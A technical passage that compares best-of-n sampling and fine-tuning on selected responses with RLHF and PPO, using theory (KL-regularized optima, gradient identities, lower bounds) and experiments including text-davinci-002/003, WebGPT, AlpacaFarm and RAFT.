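Best-of-4 and the RLHF optimum have about the same average reward, although their distributions are visibly different. Best-of-4 almost never gives the worst response, while the RLHF optimum gives the best one more often. Best-of-4 also has a slightly higher KL divergence for about the same reward. With $\beta$ lowered to 0.95, the RLHF optimum would match that KL divergence and have a mean reward of 2.13.

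The agreement depends on the rewards being fairly evenly spaced. If the fourth response had a reward of 10 instead of 3, the RLHF optimum would give it 99.9% of the probability. Best-of-4 would still give it 34%, because best-of-4 uses only the order of the rewards.

### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

Best-of-n is the exact RLHF optimum when the reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile $u$. The density $n u^{n-1}$ is proportional to $e^{(n-1)\log u}$, which is the formula for $\pi^*$ with reward $\log u$ and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$.

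This reward mostly penalizes bad responses. With four samples, the probability of a response at the 99th percentile relative to one at the 90th rises by a factor of only 1.33, while the probability of a response at the 10th percentile relative to one at the 1st rises by a factor of 1,000.

If the goal is the highest win rate at a given KL divergence, the ideal policy weights responses by $e^{u/\beta}$ instead. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, this policy would win 80.4% of comparisons with the reference model, while best-of-4 would win 80%. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, both would win 94.1%. So on this measure, even ideal reinforcement learning could barely improve on best-of-n.

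Beirami and colleagues also found that, in a model with three possible outputs, the two methods gave quite different distributions but almost the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reviews later proofs that best-of-n approaches the solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning in the limit.

Best-of-n also limits how much errors in the score can grow. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that it can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as before, so these errors can grow at most $n$-fold. The RLHF optimum has no such fixed limit, as the response with a reward of 10 illustrates.

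### From best-of-n to a trained model

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on the outputs of best-of-n, which itself involves no training. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its training examples, so a perfectly trained model would write responses with the probabilities $\pi^{(n)}$ while generating only one sample per prompt. *BOND* (2024) introduces a training algorithm designed to match this distribution more directly, and reports a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than standard reinforcement learning algorithms achieve.

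Repeating the process has the same effect as raising $n$. After one perfect round of best-of-4, the chance of a response scoring no higher than $y$ is $F(y)^4$. After a second, it is $F(y)^{16}$, the same as for best-of-16, but the two rounds need only eight samples per prompt instead of sixteen. In the four-response example, the first round raises the probability of the best response from 0.1 to 0.34, and the second raises it to 0.81. More rounds of expert iteration therefore have roughly the same effect as a smaller $\beta$ in RLHF.

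The two methods match most closely when a verifier gives each response a 1 or a 0. Fine-tuning on all the correct responses targets the reference distribution with the incorrect ones removed. The RLHF optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling, so both targets keep the correct responses in their original proportions. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the RLHF optimum is right more than 99.9% of the time.

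The two methods agree in this way only if reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty, though even a tiny one is enough. Without it, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, including one that gives the same solution each time. Reinforcement learning could end at any of them, whereas filtering has a single target.

When scores are not simply right or wrong, selecting responses with a pass mark gives a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that if a fraction $w$ of the reference model's responses pass, keeping only those gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and a win rate of $1 - w/2$. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, the pass mark has a win rate of 74%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But the pass mark gives a higher win rate for the same average number of samples. When a quarter of responses pass, finding one takes four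 samples on average, and the win rate is 87.5% with a KL divergence of 1.39.

### When the two gradients are the same

So far the comparison has been between end points. The individual training steps can also coincide. Reinforcement learning without a penalty raises the expected reward by following the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

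We can estimate the gradient of expected reward by drawing $m$ responses from the current model, multiplying each one's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ by its reward, and averaging. If successes get a reward of 1 and failures get 0, this average is the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the $k$ successes, divided by $m$. The SFT update on those successes is the same sum divided by $k$. The two updates therefore point in the same direction, and a change of learning rate makes them equal.

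GRPO appears to break this identity, since it also pushes failures down. But subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

On average over fresh samples, rewarding successes and punishing failures moves the model in the same direction as rewarding successes alone. Punishing failures makes the estimate of that direction less noisy, which can matter a lot when each prompt has only a few samples. Samineni and colleagues go further and reduce GRPO itself to a form of filtered SFT (discussed in a later section).

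With more than one problem, the methods can differ in how much weight they give each one. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the plain policy gradient maximises the average success rate $p$, rejection sampling maximises something close to the average of $\log p$, and GRPO something close to the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The derivatives of these functions show how much weight each method gives to a small improvement on a problem, here relative to a problem the model solves half the time.

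| Method | Solved 10% of the time | Solved 50% | Solved 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, or SFT on every success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT on equally many successes per problem | 5 | 1 | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 |

The first row shows that plain reinforcement learning favors easy problems as much as SFT on every success does. Capping the number of successes per problem shifts emphasis toward hard problems more than GRPO does.

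The identity holds only while the samples come from the current model. Developers who use SFT usually make many updates on one set of responses, and after the first update those responses come from a slightly older model. SFT then keeps moving the model towards the distribution of the stored examples, while reinforcement learning collects new ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that repeatedly punishing old failures can severely degrade a model, and that leaving them out prevents this. However, it also reports that a model trained only on successes stays close to its data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

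### Filtered fine-tuning as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what SFT does when the samples are no longer fresh. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected reward of the current model can be an average over the reference model's samples, provided each sample has a weight $u$ for how much more likely it has become:

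$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(y)\,R(y)\big], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

For any positive number, $u \geq 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Replacing $u$ by the smaller quantity gives

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(y)\,(1 + \log u(y))\big] \;=\; p_0\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + C$$

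Here $D^+$ is the set of successes, $p_0$ is the reference model's success rate, and $C$ does not depend on the model's parameters. SFT on the successes maximises the expectation over $D^+$, which raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

At the start of training, $u$ is 1 everywhere and the lower bound equals the true reward. A perfect round of SFT raises the lower bound or leaves it unchanged, so it can't lower the success rate on the prompts it covers. As Qin and Springenberg acknowledge, the bound is not new. Reinforcement learning researchers knew it as reward-weighted regression long before anyone applied it to language models.

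As training moves $u$ away from 1, the floor drops further below the true reward. For example, when a response has become ten times as likely, $u$ is 10 but $1 + \log u$ is only 3.3. Past some point, a change that would improve the true reward can lower the floor, so SFT will not make that change.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right lever always succeeds. The reference policy pulls each equally often, so its success rate is 75%, and its successes contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls. SFT on these successes produces a policy that pulls left one third of the time and right two thirds of the time. Its success rate is 83%, although the best policy is always to pull right. The best policy has a true reward of 1, but its lower bound is minus infinity because it gives the successful left pulls in the data a probability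 of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

This example compares SFT with reinforcement learning that has no KL penalty. With a penalty, reinforcement learning also stops short of the maximum reward, and at a $\beta$ of 0.72 it would reach exactly the same success rate as SFT. Drawing fresh samples for each round also narrows the gap, because each round then starts with a floor equal to the true reward. In the lever example, every perfect round doubles the odds in favour of the right lever, so three rounds bring the success rate to 94%.

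### Changing the weights in the loss

Another way to narrow the gap is to keep the old samples and weight them. Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which Qin and Springenberg propose, uses the loss

$$L_{\text{iw-SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim D^+}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model in training. As a response becomes more likely, its weight grows, which pushes it up further. If $q$ equals the current model, the floor equals the true reward and the gradient is the policy gradient. On the two levers, this method learns to pull right every time. It never sees the failed pulls, but dividing by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ tells it how often the reference policy tried each lever, and hence how often each one failed. The danger is that a few weights can grow enormous and drown out the rest of the data, so the researchers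 clip them.

The researchers tested iw-SFT by training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions written by Google's Gemini. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and ordinary SFT on the same data scored 56.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1% and ordinary SFT scored 60.6%. Their scores on the easier MATH500 were nearly equal. The test also matches the theory only loosely, because the correct weights require Gemini's probabilities. The researchers did not have these, so they used the Qwen model's probabilities instead.

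Their experiments on simulated robots directly compare filtered SFT and iw-SFT with reinforcement learning from stored data. When the data came from expert controllers, filtered SFT did about as well as specialised algorithms. When the data was of mixed quality, it fell behind the best of them. On a walking task, filtered SFT scored 58.8, iw-SFT with quality ratings 75.8, and the best reinforcement learning algorithm 81.8. We would expect this from the bound, since a policy has to move further from mixed data to become good.

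Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, weights tokens instead of whole responses:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \text{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The operator $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the probability inside it as a fixed number. The gradient of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, so multiplying by $\pi$ leaves $\nabla \pi$. DFT therefore maximises each token's probability rather than its logarithm. Its update is 10% smaller than SFT's for a token with probability 0.9 and a hundred times smaller for a token with probability 0.01.

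Wu and colleagues derive this by rewriting SFT as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the model's sample exactly matches the example and 0 otherwise, and each match has a weight of $1/\pi_\theta(y)$. They blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalisation. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes SFT as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning.

The algebra is right, but the diagnosis is less convincing. The weight only compensates for how rarely the model would generate the example itself, and SFT doesn't need the model to generate it because the example comes from a dataset. The updates also don't blow up at small probabilities, since $\nabla \pi$ shrinks along with $\pi$. A simpler explanation for DFT's effect is that it makes the model learn little from tokens it assigns low probability and become more confident in tokens it already considers fairly likely.

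The results fit that explanation. The table combines average scores from Wu and colleagues with tests from *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57.8 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Code | LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 |
| Medical questions, 10,000 examples | LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 |
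| Medical questions, 100,000 examples | LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 |

DFT did best with models that had already trained heavily on the subject. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Reinforcement learning similarly depends on what the model can already do, because it can reinforce only what the model samples.

Wu and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on selected responses with reinforcement learning. The small Qwen mathematics model generated four answers to each of 100,000 questions, of which about 140,000 were correct. Fine-tuning on the correct answers gave an average score of 24.0 with ordinary SFT, 31.9 with iw-SFT and 35.4 with DFT. PPO and GRPO, which used fresh samples throughout, scored 28.7 and 32.0. Fine-tuning on selected responses therefore matched reinforcement learning here, but only with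 a different loss from ordinary SFT. The comparison covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a different setup for PPO or GRPO could change the order.

Zhu and colleagues prove that DFT's lower bound on the reward is higher than ordinary SFT's whenever the model gives the training examples unequal probabilities. However, they state both bounds without the constant terms, which differ, so this doesn't establish that DFT's bound is closer to the true reward. They also find that DFT lets the model drift, as training concentrates on fewer and fewer examples. Adding a KL penalty fixed this on the medical questions with 10,000 examples, where the average score rose to 42.0, compared with 42.3 for DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO. On the same questions, iw-SFT did no better than ordinary SFT, so a theoretically tighter bound doesn't reliably produce a better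 model.

### What has to be true for the argument to hold

Both methods need a reference model that already writes good responses often enough for them to be sampled. Both target formulas multiply reference probabilities, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero. A response with a probability of one in a million can reach at most 16 in a million under best-of-16. The RLHF formula could in principle make that response common if its reward were high enough, but the algorithm would first have to sample it. Neither method is therefore likely to find the policy that the RLHF formula describes when good responses are very rare.

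The trained model must also fit its target accurately. SFT minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{target} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is large when the model gives too little probability to something in the target. RLHF minimises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is large when the model writes things that are improbable under the target. Both are zero when the fit is perfect, but they lead to different errors when it isn't. Suppose good replies to a prompt are either brief and formal or long and chatty, and the model can't represent the two styles separately. SFT will tend to cover both styles and produce some awkward mixtures, while RLHF will tend to keep one style and lose the other.

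The formulas also assume that training can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. Real models share their parameters across prompts, and developers want good answers to prompts that were not in training. Two methods with the same target on the training prompts may produce models that behave differently on new ones. Swamy and colleagues prove that the methods are equivalent under idealised conditions, then examine why reinforcement learning still often does better, which a later section discusses.

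Finally, the score has to be trustworthy. All the rewards and win rates in these formulas come from the reward model or verifier, so best-of-n is near-optimal by that measure. In the four-response example, the two methods have the same mean reward, but the RLHF optimum gives the fourth response 43% of the time and best-of-4 gives it 34%. If people disliked that response and the reward model had overrated it, RLHF would produce the worse model.

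## What did OpenAI's early models show?

The comparison between the two methods became well known through two models OpenAI sold in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained 002 by fine-tuning on selected responses and 003 with PPO, yet a table of its models, copied in *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), describes the two as having similar capabilities. The models also differed in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training method.

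### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described RLHF with PPO, so for months outsiders assumed that the instruction-following models OpenAI was selling were trained the same way. In a side note to its announcement, OpenAI mentioned that it had used a "similar but slightly different training method" for those models, but it gave no details.

In late 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers. According to the summary in Ye, Chen and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 and 002 with FeedME, which included model samples only if they were rated 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 was trained using PPO against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* dates that model to 28 November.

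The index also showed that OpenAI built 001 on davinci, the largest original GPT-3 model, and 002 on code-davinci-002, a newer model also trained on a large amount of program code. Earlier comparisons between davinci and 002 therefore mixed the effects of fine-tuning with those of a different pretrained model.

### The mode collapse mistake

Mode collapse is a failure in which a model keeps producing nearly the same output when many others would be acceptable. Three weeks before the release of text-davinci-003, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a long list of examples from text-davinci-002. Conjecture blamed RLHF in the original title.

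When asked "Are bugs real?", 002 nearly always replied that there was no single answer, and it often gave one token a probability above 99% of coming next. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while 002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request changed 002's most likely number, which usually had a probability between 10% and 70%.

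Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the variety. The answers about bugs hardly changed at 1.4, and they followed the same template until they broke down into nonsense at 1.9. Editing the beginning of an answer often made little difference either. The model adapted to the edit for a sentence or two and then returned to its usual ending, sometimes word for word.

However, the problem depended heavily on the prompt. It was most common with questions and instructions, which probably resembled the fine-tuning data. When the prompt imitated a session in the programming language Python, 002 produced random numbers that were more evenly distributed than davinci's, so it could still produce varied output with some prompts.

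It was reasonable to suspect RLHF, since reinforcement learning with no KL penalty favours a single highest-scoring response. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also cites an over-optimised summarisation model, trained with reinforcement learning, that wrote nearly all its summaries to one template. But the post's author added a correction after several sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI's index later confirmed.

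Fine-tuning on selected responses can also reduce variety, because labellers rate each response separately and nothing in the procedure penalises sameness. If "there is no one answer" earns a 7 every time, all the copies go into the training data. Some loss of variety is intended. If a model is 80% confident that a claim is true, users want it to answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" once.

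A follow-up post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried some of the same prompts on 003, which did not settle on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model (davinci), 002 and 003 showed no consistent pattern in how evenly they spread their probability. The researchers also retested a story that 002 had kept ending early by having the narrator leave. Six of davinci's first ten continuations at a low temperature also ended with someone leaving, so that example may have little to do with fine-tuning.

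The researchers suggest that RLHF's KL penalty preserves variety, while ordinary SFT has no such protection. This is plausible, but a few prompts about random numbers can't establish it. A commenter on the post objected that the researchers measured only the next token. A model can vary the wording of a poem and still write the same kind of poem every time. In the commenter's experience, 003's poetry was much more uniform than 002's, and 002 could easily vary the topic and form of Japanese verse.

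Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, also found very little variety in 003. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and compared each model's probabilities with the public's answers. On most questions, 003 assigned one answer a probability above 99%, even on topics that divide the public. So PPO did not prevent mode collapse in general, and which of the two models looks more collapsed depends on the task. A later section covers more careful measurements of variety.

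### How 002 and 003 compared

Ye and colleagues tested both models on 21 datasets covering nine language tasks. They conclude that 003 was about as good as 002 on most tasks but worse at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Without worked examples in the prompt, 003 was the best of the models they tested at labelling parts of speech and at identifying how two things in a sentence are related. They give conflicting verdicts on how well it judged whether two sentences say the same thing. In one passage they rank 003 first when the prompt has no examples, but in another they call it worse than 002.

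In one of their tests, models had to identify what reviewers thought of particular laptop features. A harder version used sentences rewritten to reverse the reviewer's opinion. The table shows these results and each model's average score on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult problems for language models. Each average is taken over the 18 scores that *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (2023) lists for that model on those tasks.

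| Test | Base model (code-davinci-002) | 002 (FeedME) | 003 (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, nine tasks | 61.1 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Laptop reviews, no examples in the prompt | 93.2 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| Laptop reviews, three examples | 97.0 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| Reversed reviews, no examples | 58.6 | 56.7 | 47.0 |
| Reversed reviews, three examples | 64.3 | 56.7 | 59.1 |

The two models nearly tied on BIG-Bench Hard, but individual measures show large differences in both directions. On one measure, 002 scored 42.0 and 003 scored 14.8, while on another, 002 scored 31.6 and 003 scored 44.0. In the laptop test, 002 led by about nine sentences out of 331 without examples, and the lead disappeared with three examples. On the reversed reviews with three examples, 003's score varied by about seven points depending on the wording of the prompt, so its lead there means little.

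The base model scored highest in every row, although Ye and colleagues tested it on only 100 samples per dataset. These tests mostly measure abilities acquired in pretraining, and 002 and 003 share the same pretrained model. On the nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, davinci averaged 39.2, so the choice of pretrained model made a difference of about 22 points, while the choice between FeedME and PPO made almost none. These results are good evidence that neither method changed these abilities much, but they give little evidence of which method produces responses people prefer.

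There is much less published evidence on preferences. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, OpenAI told developers that 003 wrote better text and could handle more complex instructions than its predecessors. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, saying 003 "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable". But Leike was comparing 003 with its base model, not with 002.

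In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had people rate both models' responses to 252 new instructions on a four-level scale. Wang and colleagues found both models impressive and called 003 the best general-purpose model available. They also warned that OpenAI's newer models were hard to compare with others because they used different data and algorithms.

### What else differed between the two models

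The same problem affects any comparison of 002 with 003. OpenAI states in its index that it generally used the best datasets available at the time, so even two models trained with the same method might have learned from different data. In the survey results, two models trained with the same method, FeedME, differed almost as much as 002 and 003 did. Santurkar and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers matched those of political moderates, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores were 0.716 for 001, 0.763 for 002 and 0.705 for 003. The FeedME models were 001 and 002, which had different pretrained models and possibly different data.

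It's also possible that 003 started from 002. Ye and colleagues describe it as an improved version of 002, but it's unclear from the public description whether PPO began from 002's parameters. If it did, comparing the two models would show how much PPO adds after FeedME's fine-tuning on selected responses, not how well PPO works instead of that fine-tuning.

The biggest complication is that some of the top-rated responses could well have come from RLHF models. Leike said in an online discussion that the responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. Leike didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, but it had been training models with PPO for the InstructGPT research.

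In that case, 002 was trained partly to imitate the results of reinforcement learning. Its similarity to 003 would then show that SFT can copy much of what RLHF produces, but not that selection could have produced the same behavior without RLHF. 002 could also have inherited its mode collapse from the models it imitated. Conjecture's follow-up post argues against this, noting that 003, an RLHF model, did not settle on 97. But 003 came out after 002, and the RLHF models that might have supplied 002's samples could have behaved differently.

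OpenAI made a useful commercial assistant whose last training stage was SFT, and replacing it with a PPO-trained model hardly changed the benchmark scores reported here. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method, which would take an experiment where both methods use the same starting model and known data. The next section covers one such experiment, AlpacaFarm's test of a method similar to FeedME.

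### WebGPT

OpenAI had already run a more controlled comparison. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-only web browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model could search, follow links and quote passages before writing an answer with references.

The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. From these they built three systems:

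- The imitation model learned from the demonstrations through SFT.
- The reinforcement learning model started from the imitation model and used PPO against a reward model, with a KL penalty.
- The best-of-n system had the imitation model produce 4, 16 or 64 answers, and the reward model picked one.

At the largest model size, 175 billion parameters, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's in 68% of comparisons, and the reinforcement learning model's answers to the imitation model's in 58%. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement learning model about 61% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement learning model gave little or no further improvement.

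By the formula in the previous section, best-of-64 should win about 98% of the time when the reward model is the judge. Its win rate with human judges was much lower, which shows how much of an apparent gain can disappear when the score is an imperfect guide to what people want.

Nakano and colleagues offer several reasons why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. Best-of-n used far more computation for each answer and, unlike reinforcement learning, didn't need its settings tuned. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by the imitation model and from best-of-n, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. The web is also unpredictable, and with 64 attempts the system could visit many more pages and judge afterwards which had been useful.

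None of the three systems used fine-tuning on selected responses, which would have meant training a model on the answers that best-of-64 picked. Such a model might not have matched best-of-64, whose results depended partly on what the searches happened to turn up. It could learn to search better, but it could not learn to reproduce the luck of the best of 64 attempts. We therefore expect that it would have won less than 68% of the time, and WebGPT's results don't show whether it would still have beaten reinforcement learning.

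The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation also depended on how carefully the researchers tuned the imitation model. They closed much of the gap they first saw by choosing a better number of passes over the demonstrations and a better sampling temperature. A comparison with a poorly tuned SFT model can therefore make reinforcement learning look much more useful than it is.

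## What happened when the methods were compared on human preferences?

From 2023, several research groups compared the two methods on open models, giving each method the same starting model and known data. Most used LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and had people or GPT-4 judge the responses. PPO did clearly better in one experiment. In others, fine-tuning on selected responses matched or beat it, mainly when the researchers used a reward model to select the responses and repeated the process many times.

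### AlpacaFarm

When OpenAI disclosed that only text-davinci-003 had used reinforcement learning, some people began to doubt that reinforcement learning mattered much. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) mentions this doubt when explaining why the field needed open replications.

They first ran SFT on LLaMA 7B with 10,000 instructions and answers. The resulting model wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better one. The researchers used these 10,000 comparisons in several ways:

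- They ran SFT on the preferred response of each pair, which they call Binary FeedME.
- They trained a reward model and used it for best-of-n.
- For expert iteration, the reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each of 20,000 new instructions, and the researchers ran SFT on the picks. They did this for one round only.
- They ran PPO against the reward model on the same new instructions, with a KL penalty.

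Crowdworkers then compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of text-davinci-003. Dubois and colleagues also ran a cheaper version of the experiment, replacing the crowdworkers with 13 combinations of prompts and OpenAI models. They flipped a quarter of the simulated training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

| Method | Win rate, human feedback and judges | Win rate, simulated feedback and judges | Average length in characters, human feedback |
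|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% | 624 to 683 |
| Best-of-n | 50.7% | 45.0% | 565 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% | 458 |
| Starting model (SFT) | 44.3% | 36.7% | 278 |
| SFT on the preferred response of each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% | 371 |

With 805 comparisons, each human win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points. PPO's lead of 9.4 points over expert iteration is therefore much too large to be due to chance. Its lead of 4.4 points over best-of-n is less certain, and expert iteration's lead of 1.4 points over the starting model could easily be due to chance.

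Three other methods were tested only in the simulated version. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8%. A variant of Quark that trained only on the highest-scoring group of responses reached 35.6%, and conditional training reached 32.4%. Neither did better than the starting model.

### Why expert iteration fell short of best-of-n

Expert iteration trained the model on responses picked the same way as in best-of-n. If that training had worked perfectly, the two methods would have had about the same win rate.

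Dubois and colleagues label the 51% best-of-$n$ result as best-of-1024 in their main results, but elsewhere they attribute it to best-of-16 and say that 16 was about the best value of $n$. Expert iteration also worked best with 16 samples, so best-of-16 is the natural comparison.

With human feedback, best-of-n improved on the starting model by 6.4 points and expert iteration by 1.4, about a fifth as much. With simulated feedback, the gains were 8.3 and 5.2 points, so expert iteration achieved about three fifths of best-of-n's gain. Fine-tuning a model on selected responses can therefore lose much of the benefit of selecting them.

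Part of the reason is that best-of-n uses the reward model to score several answers to each test instruction, while the trained model has to apply what it learned to new instructions. It was trained on only the highest-scoring of 16 responses to each training instruction, so the data didn't show which features had earned that response its score. Length seems to have been easy to learn. Expert iteration closed 63% of the gap between the starting model and best-of-16 in average length, but only about a fifth of the gap in human win rate.

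Like expert iteration, PPO had to answer new instructions without a reward model to choose among responses, yet it did better than best-of-n. So training does not by itself explain why expert iteration did worse than best-of-n. PPO also used fewer samples. Its win rate peaked after 40 to 80 steps of 512 responses each, or about 20,000 to 41,000 responses, while expert iteration generated 320,000. PPO learned from both low-scoring and high-scoring responses, and it generated new ones as the model changed.

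### Why the better of two responses is a weak filter

SFT on the preferred responses did worst, although it used the same human judgements. A simple calculation shows why we should expect little from it. If labellers always picked the better of two responses, their picks would on average be at the 67th percentile of the model's responses, whereas the best of 16 would be at the 94th. But a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. If we treat that as the chance of picking the better response, the average pick falls to the 55th percentile, so training on the preferred responses is almost the same as training on random samples.

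This method did not change the win rate with simulated judges. The 6.4-point drop with human judges is harder to explain. The starting model's 44.3% may have been somewhat high by chance, since a model with five times as much SFT data scored higher than it with simulated judges (39.2%) but lower with human judges (40.7%).

OpenAI's FeedME was much stricter than Binary FeedME, since it kept only model samples rated 7 out of 7. If one sample in twenty earned that rating, the kept samples would average about the 97th percentile. Binary FeedME keeps the winner of every pair, even if both responses are bad. OpenAI's samples may also have come from better models than the one it was training. The poor result for Binary FeedME is therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI's version worked.

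*Direct Preference Optimization* tested the same baseline, which it calls Preferred-FT, on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. In the dialogue test, DPO started from the Preferred-FT model and improved on it enough to beat the responses people had preferred in the dataset. For the summaries, GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate of about 61% and PPO about 57%, according to *Large Language Models* (2026). These results show that SFT on the preferred responses leaves some of the information in preference pairs unused, but they don't test SFT on more carefully chosen responses.

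Dong and colleagues also ran SFT on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset, as the first stage of their RAFT experiment. Their reward model gave the preferred responses an average score of 1.87 and the rejected ones 0.16. The model trained on the preferred responses scored only 0.77. Starting from that model, RAFT and PPO both reached scores above 2, higher than the average for the preferred responses.

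Whether this kind of SFT helps also depends on how good the model already is. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that had already been trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers. After training on 8,192 preferred responses, the model's Elo rating (a score from pairwise contests, here judged by GPT-4) fell from 1508 to 1312, which implies that it would win about 24% of comparisons with the old model. The researchers suggest that many preferred responses in the public datasets are quite bad, even though they are better than the rejected ones. When the researchers trained the original LLaMA on preferred responses instead, it became a competitive baseline by reward score.

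### Repeated selection with a reward model

RAFT and SuperHF are closer to PPO than AlpacaFarm's expert iteration was, because the model writes new responses throughout training.

In the RAFT experiment, each round used 2,048 prompts, with up to 32 responses to each. With 32 responses per prompt, training leveled off after about 10 to 12 rounds, and RAFT then had an average reward of 2.29 on unseen prompts. The two PPO models, which used different KL penalties, scored 2.08 and 2.16. With eight responses per prompt and the same sampling temperature, RAFT scored 2.14, about the same as PPO.

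Seven people compared responses to 100 prompts. They preferred RAFT to the lower-scoring PPO model 66 times, preferred PPO 14 times and called 20 ties. Against the higher-scoring PPO model, they preferred RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times, with 24 ties. If those two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. GPT-4 favoured RAFT more strongly in that comparison, by 69 to 28.

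Dong and colleagues updated the whole model with RAFT, but to save memory they ran PPO with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters. They tried three KL penalties and two learning rates for PPO but otherwise mostly kept a software library's default settings. The results show that RAFT can compete with an ordinary PPO run, but they are weaker evidence that it can beat a good one.

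RAFT also fell short of best-of-n, as expert iteration did in AlpacaFarm. The starting model's best-of-32 responses had an average reward of 3.43, while the trained model's responses averaged 2.29. In theory, one perfect round of training should have reached 3.43, and later rounds should have exceeded it.

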